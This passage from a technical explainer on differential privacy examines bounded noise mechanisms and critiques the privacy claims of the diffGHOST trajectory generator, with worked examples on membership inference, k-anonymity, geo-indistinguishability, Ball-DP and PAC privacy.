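Chen and Hale apply the same idea to Gaussian noise. Their bounded Gaussian mechanism keeps outputs within a fixed range and satisfies DP with δ = 0, which the ordinary Gaussian mechanism cannot do because its privacy loss grows without limit in the tails. Truncation removes the tails, but the privacy loss still grows up to the ends of the range, so a wide range requires large noise. For the city's range of 100 km, their formula gives a σ of about 4.6 km before truncation, compared with 0.81 km for the ordinary Gaussian mechanism at δ = 10⁻⁶. Laplace noise is a much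 better choice for a single number like this one.

Projecting onto a ball around the data resembles clamping, except that the limits depend on the private value. This uses the private data again, so the post-processing theorem doesn't apply. Suppose the clipped mean is 42.1 km under one dataset and 42.0 km under its neighbour. After projection, the results lie between 41.6 and 42.6 km for the first dataset and between 41.5 and 42.5 km for the second. The first dataset gives a result above 42.5 km with probability 6.8%. It gives exactly 41.6 km with probability 4.1%, because projection moves every lower result to that point. Both outcomes have probability zero under the second dataset, so δ must be at least 0.109.

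Projection is even worse in high dimensions. In 512 dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has a length close to 22.6σ. If the organisation then projects the noisy samples onto a ball of radius 20σ, more than 99.9% of them end up exactly on its surface. When two such balls have different centres, a random point on one surface has zero probability of also lying on the other. An observer can therefore tell the centres apart by checking which one is exactly 20σ from the sample, so even the smallest movement of the centre pushes δ above 0.999.

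DP-SGD also limits each example's gradient to a ball, but it does so before adding noise, and the ball is always centred at zero. Projecting the noisy value onto a ball around the private value removes noise without reducing the record's influence.

### Bounded noise with a proof

A bound on the noise rules out δ = 0, but it is compatible with a small positive δ when the size of the noise comes from a known sensitivity. The clearest example is the truncated Laplacian mechanism, which Geng, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Utility Tradeoff in Approximate Differential Privacy*, introduced for a single number. The noise has a density proportional to e^(−ε|x|/Δ) between −A and A, and zero outside, where

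A = (Δ/ε) · ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/(2δ))

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the fraction is about 859,141 and its logarithm is 13.66, so the noise never exceeds about 13.7 times the sensitivity.

The proof compares the noise with a copy of itself shifted by Δ. Wherever both densities are positive, their ratio is at most e^ε, as in the ordinary Laplace mechanism. Only the last stretch of length Δ before one of the edges has no counterpart in the shifted copy. Its probability is

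(e^ε − 1) / (2(e^(εA/Δ) − 1))

Setting this equal to δ and solving for A gives the formula above. All of δ is therefore used for the outputs that only one dataset can produce, and ε covers the other outputs.

This is why the bound can be so much smaller than for uniform noise. Uniform noise is as likely at the edge as at the centre, but at ε = 1 the truncated Laplacian density falls by a factor of 2.72 with every sensitivity of distance. By the edge it is about 860,000 times lower than at the centre. As ε approaches zero, the density flattens and the mechanism turns into uniform noise. For δ = 0.000001:

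| ε | Largest possible noise A | Average size of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 500,000Δ | 250,000Δ |
| 0.01 | 852Δ | 100Δ |
| 0.1 | 109Δ | 10Δ |
| 0.5 | 25.4Δ | 2Δ |
| 1 | 13.7Δ | Δ |

With this mechanism at ε = 0.5, the city could promise that its published figure is never more than 2.54 km from the clipped mean. Ordinary Laplace noise with the same ε would exceed that distance about three times in a million, so the limit barely changes the average error. If the city limited the noise to 0.5 km instead, δ would be 0.029.

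Geng and colleagues found that the truncated Laplacian needed less noise than the best possible Gaussian in every case they compared, with ε from 0.0001 to 10 and δ from 0.000001 to 0.1. However, its rare failures are more serious than those of Gaussian noise, because an output in the last stretch identifies the dataset with certainty. Geng and colleagues suggest adding a very thin tail beyond A so that every output is possible under every dataset.

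Similar designs exist for whole numbers. *Differentially Private Mechanisms for Count Queries* (2020) describes bounded noise for counts that must never become negative. With ε and the chance of an error fixed, widening the noise from 9 possible values to 13 significantly reduces δ.

Truncated Laplace noise is now routine in theoretical work, including *Private Evaluation of High-Dimensional Functions* (2026), but the terminology is confusing. *On the Curse of Dimensionality in Private Sparse Covariance Estimation and PCA* (2026) uses "bounded Laplace" for noise cut off at a distance of at least (Δ/ε) · ln(4/δ) from the true value, which is 15.2 times the sensitivity Δ at ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001. Holohan and colleagues use the same name for redrawing the noise until the result falls within a fixed range, and "truncation" for clamping. Anyone told that a product uses bounded or truncated noise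 therefore has to find out whether the limits are public or move with the data.

### Bounded noise on many numbers

An abrupt edge is a disadvantage when a release contains many numbers, because each of them adds another chance of an output that only one dataset can produce. Dagan and Kur (2021), in *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy*, use noise that fades out smoothly instead. To each of k numbers they add independent noise x between −R and R. One of their densities is proportional to

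exp(−1/(1 − (x/R)²)²)

and the bound is

R = c · Δ · √(k · ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here Δ is the most that one record can change any of the k numbers, and c is a constant that depends on the shape of the density.

This density is almost zero close to the edge. If R is 100Δ, for example, the density at a distance Δ from the edge is proportional to e^(−2,525). Impossible outputs therefore contribute almost nothing to δ, even over thousands of numbers. Nearly all of δ comes from the chance that ordinary privacy losses add up to more than ε. Much of that total cancels, as in advanced composition, so R only has to grow with √k.

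If one record can change all k numbers by Δ, it can move the whole vector by √k · Δ, and R is that distance multiplied by c · √ln(1/δ)/ε. The radius of the uniform ball is much larger because it grows in proportion to 1/δ rather than √ln(1/δ). For δ = 0.000001, 1/δ is a million, while √ln(1/δ) is about 3.7.

Dagan and Kur calculated the error from their bounded noise and from the Gaussian mechanism at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For a million queries, the limit that the largest error stays below with 95% probability was 29% lower with their noise. For 1,000 queries, the two limits were equal. Their proof covers ε up to 1 and requires that δ is not too small for the number of queries. They also show that independent bounded noise cannot match the best possible error rate when δ is extremely small.

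All these mechanisms scale their noise to the sensitivity Δ, which nobody can usefully bound for an ordinarily trained generator. Suppose the organisation with Alice's record generates points on a map 40 km wide. The only bound it can prove on the sensitivity of the east–west coordinate is the full 40 km. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, truncated Laplace noise on this coordinate of a single sample would average about 40 km in magnitude and could reach 547 km.

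## Does noise in a ball make synthetic trajectories indistinguishable?

diffGHOST, a trajectory generator from the telecoms company Orange, adds noise to finished routes and keeps the results inside a ball. Guépin, Cisse and colleagues (2026), in *diffGHOST*, write that this produces "an indistinguishability between the generated traces". They don't claim differential privacy, which they consider too costly for trajectories. They claim that the method removes memorised routes and gives the noisy ones k-anonymity, an older standard under which each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. They leave membership inference, and attacks that guess a person's unknown attributes, to later work.

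### How diffGHOST works

Each route has 256 points. The method has four steps:

1. Train a VAE that compresses each route to four numbers. These numbers give the route's position in what researchers call the latent space.
2. Divide the latent space into box-shaped cells with a k-d tree, an algorithm that splits the data repeatedly along one coordinate at a time. Similar routes tend to share a cell.
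3. Train a diffusion model on the same routes and tell it which cell each one belongs to. To generate a route, choose a cell and let the model produce a route of that kind.
4. Test each cell's generated routes for memorisation. If too many fail, add noise to all the generated routes from that cell.

The test in step 4 compares routes by their Fréchet distance. This is the largest gap between two people who walk one route each from start to finish, never turning back, and adjust their speeds to keep that gap as small as possible. For each generated route, the test divides the distance to the nearest real route in the same cell by the distance to the second nearest. If the ratio is below 1/2, the generated route counts as memorised. A generated route 20 m from Alice's and 100 m from the next nearest real route has a ratio of 0.2, so it fails.

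To add noise, the method averages the cell's generated routes and draws a ball of radius r around each point of the average route. (Guépin and colleagues call this radius δ, but it is a distance and has no connection with the δ of differential privacy.) For a generated point at distance s from the centre of its ball, the Laplace noise on each coordinate has scale

b = |r − s| / 100

This is one hundredth of the distance to the edge. If the noisy point falls outside the ball, the method moves it back to the edge.

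### What the experiments found

Guépin and colleagues tested diffGHOST on a million simulated routes and on 45,998 half-hour routes from GeoLife. The simulated population was 999,000 commuters and 1,000 travellers with unusual routes. The latent space had 65,536 cells for the simulated data, with about 15 routes per cell on average, and 4,096 cells for GeoLife, with about 11.

They picked 100 cells at random from each dataset and generated between half and 16 times as many routes as each cell contained, repeating each run ten times. They flagged a cell if the number of memorised routes ever exceeded a limit that depended on how many they had generated:

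| Dataset | Flagged cells before noise | Flagged cells after noise |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 18 of 100 | 0 |
| GeoLife | 51 of 100 | 0 |

Eight of the 18 simulated cells exceeded the limit every time. Memorisation therefore varies greatly between cells, which an average over the whole model would hide.

If no cells are flagged in a sample of 100, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), or around 1,900 of the 65,536 simulated cells.

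The generator also produced useful routes. Its density error on GeoLife was about 0.39, compared with 1.1 for DiffTraj, on a scale from 0 for identical maps to 2 for maps with no overlap. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the real routes gave a lower error of 0.21 but made the speeds unrealistic.

### Similar outputs can still expose a record

diffGHOST tries to make the routes from one cell resemble each other. Differential privacy compares something else: the probabilities of the outputs with and without one person's record.

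Suppose a cell's generator has memorised Alice's route and returns it every time. Nobody can tell its outputs apart, but all of them reveal where Alice went. The average route is also Alice's, so pulling the outputs towards it would not help. When Guépin and colleagues made the ball very small, the noisy routes became almost identical to the average route, which they acknowledge could itself contain traces of memorisation.

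### The radius measures a different kind of change

The radius comes from a theorem about the VAE's decoder, the network f that turns four latent numbers into a route. Let L be its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If a cell has diagonal d and centre c, every point z in the cell is at most d/2 from c, so

‖f(z) − f(c)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − c‖ ≤ L · d/2

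A ball of radius L · d/2 therefore contains every route that the decoder can produce from that cell.

This theorem is correct, but it varies the input to a fixed decoder, whereas the definition of DP varies a training record, which changes the network itself. A generator that returns Alice's route whatever its input has L = 0, so its ball has radius zero and its noise has scale zero. The ratio test would flag this cell, but the method would leave its routes unchanged. Similarly, a generator whose outputs barely vary within a cell gets a small ball, even if they barely vary because it has memorised a single record.

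The theorem also doesn't cover the diffusion model that generates the routes. Guépin and colleagues estimate a new L for that model from its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output. The full matrix is too large to compute, so they use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. They do this at 300 random inputs per cell.

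The Lipschitz constant is the largest stretching at any input, and testing 300 inputs can easily miss it. The derivatives are also taken with respect to the diffusion model's starting noise, whereas d is a length in the VAE's latent space. Multiplying the estimated constant by d therefore gives no proven bound on the model's routes.

In the experiments, radii between an eighth and a quarter of L · d/2 produced the most useful routes. Guépin and colleagues chose the radius by reducing the noise and repeating the memorisation test, so the noise is ad hoc even though it started from a theorem.

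### How much the noise hides

Suppose the ball has a radius of 1 km. A generated point at its centre gets noise with a scale of 10 m, a point 900 m from the centre gets noise with a scale of 1 m, and a point on the edge gets no noise. The points that differ most from the rest of the cell therefore get the least noise, unless they start outside the ball and the method pulls them in.

The projection rarely affects a point that starts inside, because the noise would have to be about 100 times its scale to move the point past the edge. The chance of this is below 10⁻³⁰.

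For Laplace noise, the largest privacy loss is the distance one record moves a value, divided by b. If one record moved a single coordinate by the whole distance to the edge, the loss would be 100. A route has 512 coordinates, and their losses can add up:

| Movement caused by one record, as a share of the distance to the edge | Largest loss, one coordinate | Largest loss, all 512 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
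| 100% | 100 | 51,200 |
| 10% | 10 | 5,120 |
| 1% | 1 | 512 |
| 0.002% | 0.002 | about 1 |

In the 1 km ball, a total loss of 1 would require that one record never move any coordinate by more than about 2 cm. The table also assumes b is the same for both datasets, but in diffGHOST b depends on the generated point and the ball. Both can change with the record, so the true loss can be larger.

The noise does not even make two routes from the same cell indistinguishable. If two points near the centre are 100 m apart along one axis and each has noise of scale 10 m added, an observer who sees one noisy point and guesses the nearer original is right more than 99% of the time.

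### The data decides where the noise goes

The private routes determine the VAE, the cells, the diffusion model, the average route, the radius and whether a cell gets noise. Suppose Alice's cell passes the memorisation test without her record and fails with it, so the cell gets noise only when her record is included. Independent noise on every point makes a route jagged, so jagged routes from that cell reveal that her record is in the data, just as a non-zero answer revealed the fourth resident's record in the median example.

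Her record can also move the average route and the ball with it, which rules out DP with δ = 0.

### One test triggers the noise and certifies it

diffGHOST adds noise to routes that fail the ratio test and then counts how many still fail it. This is a reasonable check that the noise changed the ratio, but it can't show that the routes no longer reveal anything.

Suppose a generated route is an exact copy of Alice's, and the next real route in the cell is 100 m away, so the ratio is 0. Now suppose the noise moves only one of the route's 256 points, to a spot 100 m from the nearest part of Alice's route. The Fréchet distance depends on the largest gap, so the distance to Alice's route becomes 100 m. The distance to the other real route is at most 200 m by the triangle inequality. The ratio is therefore at least 1/2, and the route passes even though its other 255 points are Alice's.

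The test can also miss copies when no noise has been added. If Alice drives to work along the same road every day, the cell may contain two of her journeys. A generated route 5 m from Monday's journey and 8 m from Tuesday's has a ratio of 0.63, so it passes. Each GeoLife user contributed about 250 of the half-hour routes on average, so repeated journeys should be common.

Repeated journeys matter because models may memorise them more. *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) studied models that predict a person's next location, using three datasets of 6,132 to 99,610 users each. In some settings, up to 85% of the training trajectories showed strong signs of memorisation, and people with regular routines were the most exposed. These models don't generate whole synthetic datasets, so we can't assume the 85% figure applies to diffGHOST.

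Kouam and colleagues also measured memorisation of single locations, pairs of important places and short segments. A generated route could link Alice's home to her clinic by a different road than the one she took, and a test based on the largest gap between whole routes could easily miss that link.

The ratio test originally had a different purpose. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) used it with a threshold of 1/3 to find when models trained on small images of faces begin to copy. A rough measure was enough because they needed to follow a trend during training. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that memorisation has no single operational definition, which makes thresholds hard to compare between models. diffGHOST's threshold of 1/2 flags more routes than 1/3 would, and Guépin and colleagues chose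 it partly because people could clearly tell routes apart at that level.

### k-anonymity

The other claim is k-anonymity, a standard that Samarati and Sweeney introduced in 1998 for tables of personal records. Quasi-identifiers are attributes, such as age and postcode, that an attacker might find elsewhere next to a name. A table is k-anonymous if each combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k records. An attacker who knows Alice's age and postcode then finds at least k matching records and can't tell which one is hers.

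*On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy* describes k-anonymity as a requirement on the released records. Anyone who knows which attributes are quasi-identifiers can therefore check it by examining the table, which is not possible for differential privacy.

Even an exactly k-anonymous table can reveal sensitive information. If all k patients who match Alice have the same disease, an attacker learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas (2015), in *From t-Closeness to Differential Privacy and Vice Versa in Data Anonymization*, explain that basic k-anonymity protects only against identity disclosure.

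Trajectories are harder to anonymise because any location on a route might be a quasi-identifier. Each published route would then have to be identical to at least k − 1 others. Abul, Bonchi and Nanni tried an existing k-anonymity algorithm on a small set of truck routes in *Never Walk Alone* (2008). The algorithm replaced 99.9% of the points with the most general value possible, which destroyed nearly all the information.

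Abul and colleagues proposed (k, δ)-anonymity as an alternative that distorts the data less. Here δ is a distance, the uncertainty radius of a recorded location. To save power, a tracking device may report a new position only when it is more than δ from the position the server predicts. Abul and colleagues reasoned that two routes within δ of each other at every moment are indistinguishable. A database has (k, δ)-anonymity if every route belongs to a group of at least k routes in which each pair meets this condition. Their method, Never Walk Alone, clusters similar routes and moves their points just far enough to satisfy it.

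### Why closeness does not give k-anonymity

*On the privacy offered by (k, δ)-anonymity* (Trujillo-Rasua and Domingo-Ferrer, 2013) proves that (k, δ)-anonymity does not guarantee trajectory k-anonymity for any δ above zero. Under trajectory k-anonymity, an attacker who knows part of someone's route can link it to the right published route with probability at most 1/k.

Their proof, which they repeat in *Privacy in spatio-temporal databases*, needs only two people with one recorded location each. The two locations are a distance t apart, where 0 < t ≤ δ, so the pair satisfies (2, δ)-anonymity. The attacker knows where one of the two people really was, for example because they met, but not which record belongs to that person. Because recording is imprecise, the real position can be anywhere in a disc of radius δ around the recorded one.

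The attacker chooses the nearer record. This fails only if the real position lies on the wrong record's side of the line halfway between the two. That line cuts off less than half of the disc, so the attacker is right more than half the time, which breaks 2-anonymity. With k people, the same strategy succeeds with probability above 1/k.

If the real position is equally likely to be anywhere in the disc, the area of the part beyond the line gives the success rate:

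| Distance t between the two records | Chance of a correct guess from one location |
|---|---|
| δ/10 | 53% |
| δ/2 | 66% |
| δ | 80% |

The attacker's advantage is small for one location and two very close records, but it grows with longer routes. At t = δ/10, about 6.4% of one disc lies outside the other, and a real position in that part rules out the wrong record. An attacker who knows 20 positions with independent errors has a 73% chance of having at least one such position, and with 256 positions it is almost certain. Location errors usually persist from one moment to the next, so a real attacker would learn more slowly.

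The proof depends on what the attacker knows, which Abul and colleagues did not specify. Under Trujillo-Rasua and Domingo-Ferrer's definition, Never Walk Alone gives trajectory k-anonymity only when δ is zero and the k published routes are identical.

diffGHOST publishes generated routes instead of altered real ones, so this proof doesn't apply to it directly. But its claim of k-anonymity also relies on putting routes close together, and it has further gaps. Two points in a ball of radius r can be 2r apart, which is twice the distance that (k, δ)-anonymity allows for a δ of the same size. Guépin and colleagues also take k to be the number of real routes in the cell, whereas the routes in the ball are generated ones, and these could all be copies of one real route. Even if the generator used all the real routes equally, several or all of them might belong to one person.

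They suggest the newer method in *k-scale* (Mishra and Fiore, 2026) as a possible replacement for their noise. It makes location and time less precise until at least k routes are identical, and it can handle a million routes. This satisfies trajectory k-anonymity, but Mishra and Fiore call their method "no silver bullet". They designed it to stop attackers from linking known facts to a single record, and do not address attacks that infer someone's attributes or presence in the dataset.

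### What membership attacks find in other generators

Privacy tests of trajectory generators are still uncommon. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed representative models and found no privacy evaluation for the VAEs and diffusion models. A few GANs had some evaluation, but none of the models had been tested with a membership inference attack.

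They then attacked four models with full access to the weights. As in the attacks on fine-tuned language models, guessing would score 0.5:

| Model | Type | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| MoveSim | GAN | 0.70 |
| LSTM-TrajGAN | GAN | 0.50 |
| DiffTraj | Diffusion | 0.50 |
| Diff-RNTraj | Diffusion | 0.49 |

The low score for LSTM-TrajGAN, which turns real routes into synthetic ones, is misleading. In *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026) attacked the same model on the same New York check-in data and were right 98.5% of the time. They looked for the routes the model had received as input, while Bouras and colleagues looked for the routes it had been trained on. Their attack measured how close a person's real route was to the nearest released one. It was just as accurate when the attacker prepared using only the released data, and it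 was right 82% of the time when the attacker knew only a quarter of the person's visits.

Earlier researchers had considered LSTM-TrajGAN private because a program trained on real routes to link routes to users was 94% accurate on real routes but 46% accurate on synthetic ones. When Cherigui and colleagues trained the program on synthetic routes instead, its accuracy was 76%.

Two of diffGHOST's creators, Guépin and Legendre, worked on this study, which recommends membership inference as the main privacy test and warns against relying on distances. The study's attack does not transfer directly to diffGHOST, which generates routes from random noise and a cell. The attack Bouras and colleagues used on diffusion models could be adapted to diffGHOST, but a score near 0.5 would be weak evidence of safety, as LSTM-TrajGAN shows.

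### What a DP claim would need

diffGHOST could get a DP guarantee from private training. Orange would first have to choose a unit of privacy, preferably a person, and train both the VAE and the diffusion model with DP-SGD. The cell boundaries would have to be fixed in advance or come from a DP algorithm. With an ordinary k-d tree, one record can shift a boundary and change the cell labels of other people's routes, so the sum of gradients could change by more than the clipping norm.

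The choice of which cells to generate from also affects privacy. Drawing them from the training set, as Guépin and colleagues do when they measure usefulness, uses the private data again. Orange could instead give every cell equal weight or use differentially private counts.

With these changes, computing the average route and the radius would be post-processing, since both depend only on the trained models and the generated routes. The ratio test compares generated routes with real ones, so it would not be post-processing, and Orange would have to drop it or count its privacy loss. The noise added to the generated routes would then be unnecessary for the guarantee.

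If Orange kept ordinary training, it would need a proven bound on how far one person's data can move a generated route. It would have to scale the noise to that bound and add it to all 512 coordinates in every cell, not only in those that failed a test. Any limits on the noisy points would have to be public and fixed, such as the city boundary. Every released route would add to the total privacy loss.

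## Can noise on finished samples be calibrated so that it does give a guarantee?

Noise on finished samples does give differential privacy if every sample lies in a fixed public range and the noise is large enough to make any two points in that range hard to tell apart. The guarantee then holds for any model, even one that has memorised every record. But noise that large makes an image or a route useless.

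### The proof

Let K(S | x) be the probability that the noisy version of a sample x lands in a set S. Suppose that for every set S and every two points x and x′ in the range,

K(S | x) ≤ e^ε · K(S | x′) + δ

A model trained on D produces x with some distribution, and a model trained on the neighbouring dataset D′ produces x′ with another. The inequality holds for every pair of points, so it still holds after averaging the left side over the first distribution and the right side over the second. These averages are the probabilities of the released outputs, which gives

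Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

This is the definition of DP. The proof does not require a bound on the effect of one record, and it does not use any privacy that the randomness of sampling might add. The organisation can clamp each sample to the public range and then apply the Laplace or Gaussian mechanism, using the diameter of the range (the largest distance between two of its points) as the sensitivity.

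The condition on K is called local differential privacy. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) describes it as requiring that any two possible inputs lead to similar distributions over the disclosed output. It usually protects people who don't trust the organisation collecting their data, because each person's phone randomises their record before sending it. Here the input is a generated sample instead of a person's record.

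*Local Differential Privacy Is Equivalent to Contraction of E_γ-Divergence* (Asoodeh, Aliakbarpour and Calmon, 2021) gives a sharper result. For a given ε and pair of datasets, let δ₀ be the smallest delta that the samples satisfy before noise is added. After noise designed for δ is added, the samples satisfy the inequality with δ · δ₀. If the only effect of Alice's record is that 1% of samples show her farmhouse, δ₀ is 0.01, and noise designed for δ = 10⁻⁵ achieves 10⁻⁷. However, the organisation can't claim the smaller figure without a bound on δ₀ for every neighbouring pair, because otherwise it knows only that δ₀ is at most 1.

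### The price for one image

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value lies between 0 and 1, the greatest possible distance between two images is √3,072 ≈ 55.4, the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact condition of Balle and Wang requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 3.73 times this sensitivity, or about 207 for every value in the image.

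Clamping the noisy values to the range between 0 and 1 is post-processing, so it preserves the guarantee, but the image is still random static. About six of the 3,072 values end up strictly between 0 and 1, and the rest become exactly 0 or 1. A value that was 1 in the original image has a 50.1% chance of ending up above one half.

A weaker guarantee still requires too much noise for the image to be usable. At ε = 10, the noise is about 28 per value. Balle and Wang prove that, for large ε and any δ of practical interest, σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε). Noise of 0.1 per value would leave the image grainy but recognisable, and by this bound its ε would be at least 153,600.

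Routes would also need too much noise to remain useful. For a route of 256 points in a city 40 km square, the diameter of the range is about 905 km, so the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 3,400 km in each coordinate.

Since the noise distribution is public, software can try to remove the noise without weakening the guarantee. Balle and Wang derive the best correction for normally distributed original values. If those values vary around a public average with a standard deviation of 0.25, the correction multiplies each noisy deviation from that average by about 0.0000015. The result is practically the average image, whatever the generator produced. A more elaborate denoiser could turn the static into a realistic picture, but nearly all of the picture's content would come from the denoiser.

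### More samples need more noise

When phones randomise their owners' records, each person's data affects only one message, so a person's epsilon doesn't grow as more people take part. But every sample from a generator can depend on Alice's record, so each additional sample adds to her privacy loss.

To cover m images with one guarantee, the organisation can treat them as a single point with 3,072m values. The diameter of the range then grows with √m, and so does the noise:

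| Images released | Diameter of the range | Noise per value at ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4 | 207 |
| 100 | 554 | 2,070 |
| 1,000 | 1,753 | 6,540 |
| 50,000 | 12,394 | 46,200 |

If the organisation released 100 images and kept the noise at 207, ε would rise from 1 to about 14.

Averaging the images doesn't help the people who use them either. Each of m images needs √m times more noise than a single released image would, and averaging them reduces the noise by the same factor. The average therefore has noise of 207 per value however many images the organisation releases.

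With DP-SGD, by contrast, the ε of 3.14 for the run with 50,000 records covers any number of images.

DP-SGD hides the effect of one record, but full-range noise hides every difference between two datasets, because the proof would hold even if D and D′ had no records in common. The noise therefore also hides facts about the population, such as a link between smoking and cancer, which DP is meant to let people learn.

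### Does a smaller range help?

An organisation could compress each sample to a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and clip the list to a maximum length before adding noise. If that length is 1, the diameter is 2 and the noise at ε = 1 is only about 7.5 per number. But clipping shrinks the signal along with the noise. What matters is the ratio between them, and this depends on how many numbers there are:

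| Numbers in the sample | Noise length relative to the largest signal, ε = 1 | The same at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (small image) | 413 | 55 |
| 512 (route of 256 points) | 169 | 23 |
| 8 | 21 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 1.0 |

The signal here is the distance from the centre of the range. Reducing an image to four numbers improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of almost 28, but even at ε = 10 the noise is twice as long as the largest possible signal. Buchholz and colleagues' private embedding, which used eight numbers and Laplace noise, had the same problem.

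The encoder that produces the embedding can be trained on private data without DP, because the proof holds for any point in the range. The decoder must still be trained either on public data or with DP.

Full-range noise works best when a sample has only a few possible values. Randomised response, an example in Asoodeh and colleagues, reports the true value out of k possibilities with probability e^ε/(k − 1 + e^ε) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. At ε = 1, it reports a yes-or-no answer correctly 73% of the time. The rate falls to 23% with ten possible answers and to 0.27% with a map of 1,000 cells.

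Even in these cases, the noise makes estimates much less accurate. Asoodeh and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for ε up to 1, local DP reduces the effective sample size from n to about ε²n. At ε = 0.1, answers from 10,000 people therefore give about as much information as 100 answers without noise.

### Metric DP: hiding a point among its neighbours

Smaller noise can satisfy a weaker definition. Metric differential privacy lets the allowed privacy loss grow with the distance between two inputs, so nearby points are hard to tell apart and distant ones are not. The version for locations is geo-indistinguishability, which Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, designed for phone users who want nearby recommendations without revealing exactly where they are. For all locations x and x′ and every set S, it requires

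K(S | x) ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · K(S | x′)

where d is the distance between them. The unit of ε is now "per metre" or "per kilometre", so its value means nothing without the unit.

Their mechanism moves the true location x to a point z with density

(ε²/2π) · e^(−ε · d(x, z))

As with ordinary Laplace noise, moving the true location from x to x′ changes the density by a factor of at most e^(ε · d(x, x′)).

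Suppose a user wants a privacy loss of at most 1 between locations 200 m apart, which means ε = 0.005 per metre. The mechanism moves the location by 400 m on average and by less than 950 m in 95% of cases. A restaurant search still works with that much error. But for locations 5 km apart, the permitted loss is 25, which gives no protection.

How much this protects a user also depends on how far apart the user's possible locations are. Andrés and colleagues describe an attacker who knows that someone is at an airport but not which one. Any useful report reveals the city, and therefore the airport. Alice's farmhouse has the same problem if it is the only house for miles.

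Adding this noise to a generated location protects that location's exact position, but not the training record behind it. In the farmhouse example, if Alice's record is in the data, a noisy sample with ε = 0.005 per metre lands within 950 m of the farmhouse with probability at least 0.95%. If her record is not in the data, the probability is at most about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is at least about 280,000 times smaller. The noise therefore satisfies geo-indistinguishability but still reveals that her record is present.

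The guarantee can extend to the records if there is a bound on how much the output changes when the records change. Andrés and colleagues show that if moving every input location by at most some distance moves the result by at most Δ times that distance, then noise that gives the result a guarantee of ε gives the input locations a guarantee of Δε. For the centroid of a group, Δ is 1, because the centroid never moves further than the person who moved furthest. For an ordinarily trained generator, nobody knows Δ, and a bound on it would still not cover adding or removing a record.

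The guarantee also weakens as a route gets longer. With independent noise on each of n points, the parameter for the whole route is nε. To keep the loss at 1 for two 256-point routes that stay within 200 m of each other, this method would have to move each point by about 102 km on average. Andrés and colleagues expect noise designed for the whole route to do better.

### Ball-DP: hiding only nearby substitutions

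*Ball Differential Privacy* (Margaryan and Gupta, 2026) weakens a different part of the definition. Ball-DP keeps the usual inequality with ε and δ, but applies it only to datasets that differ in one record whose two versions are within a distance r of each other. The ball is in the space of records, and the noise is ordinary, unbounded Gaussian noise. Every substitution within the radius gets the same ε, unlike in metric DP, and the definition gives no guarantee for substitutions outside it.

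The method adds the noise once, to the weights of a trained classifier, and needs a training loss that is strongly convex, which means it curves upward everywhere like a bowl and has a single minimum. If one record moves by at most r, the slope of the average loss over n records changes by at most Lr/n, where L measures how strongly the loss responds to a record. If the curvature is at least λ, the minimum moves by at most

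Lr / (λn)

This is the sensitivity, so halving r halves the noise. If r covers every possible substitution, Ball-DP becomes ordinary replace-one DP.

Ball-DP was 0.57 to 36.47 percentage points more accurate than standard DP on seven classification tasks at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, with r set to the median distance between records of the same class. The largest gain was on BANKING77, a set of customer questions to a bank, where accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.6%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.7%.

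Margaryan and Gupta also tested an attacker who knows every other record and has to pick the missing one from ten candidates. At ε = 2, the theoretical limit on the success rate is 20.2%, and the attack never exceeded 17.8%. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. At ε = 8, with similarly chosen candidates from CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 37% of the time against Ball-DP and 28% against standard DP. So Ball-DP's smaller noise gave less protection in practice at the same ε.

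A 1 km ball around Alice's farmhouse would hide exactly where in that area she lives, but not that somebody lives there. The experiments also never hid a record's class label, and they set r using the distances in each benchmark. With private data, choosing r that way would itself need a privacy guarantee, as Margaryan and Gupta acknowledge. The bigger obstacle for synthetic data is that the sensitivity bound requires a bowl-shaped loss. A neural generator's loss has many minima, so the bound does not apply to it.

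### PAC privacy: limiting what an attacker can reconstruct

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, assume that the private dataset X comes from a known probability distribution. The attacker knows this distribution and the mechanism, sees the output, and tries to achieve some goal, such as recovering a record to within a chosen error. Let q be the best chance of success before the release and p the chance after it. Then

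p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

where I is the mutual information between the dataset and the output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other on average. The left side measures how far the release has moved the attacker's chance of success. The inequality holds because the attacker's guess is a computation on the output, and no computation can increase the information in it.

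One value of I limits every attack, but how useful the limit is depends on q. These are the highest success rates that the inequality allows, with I in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

| I | q = 1 in a million | q = 1 in 100 | q = 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 2.7% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 22% | 95% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 36% | 100% |
| 10 | 76% | 100% | 100% |

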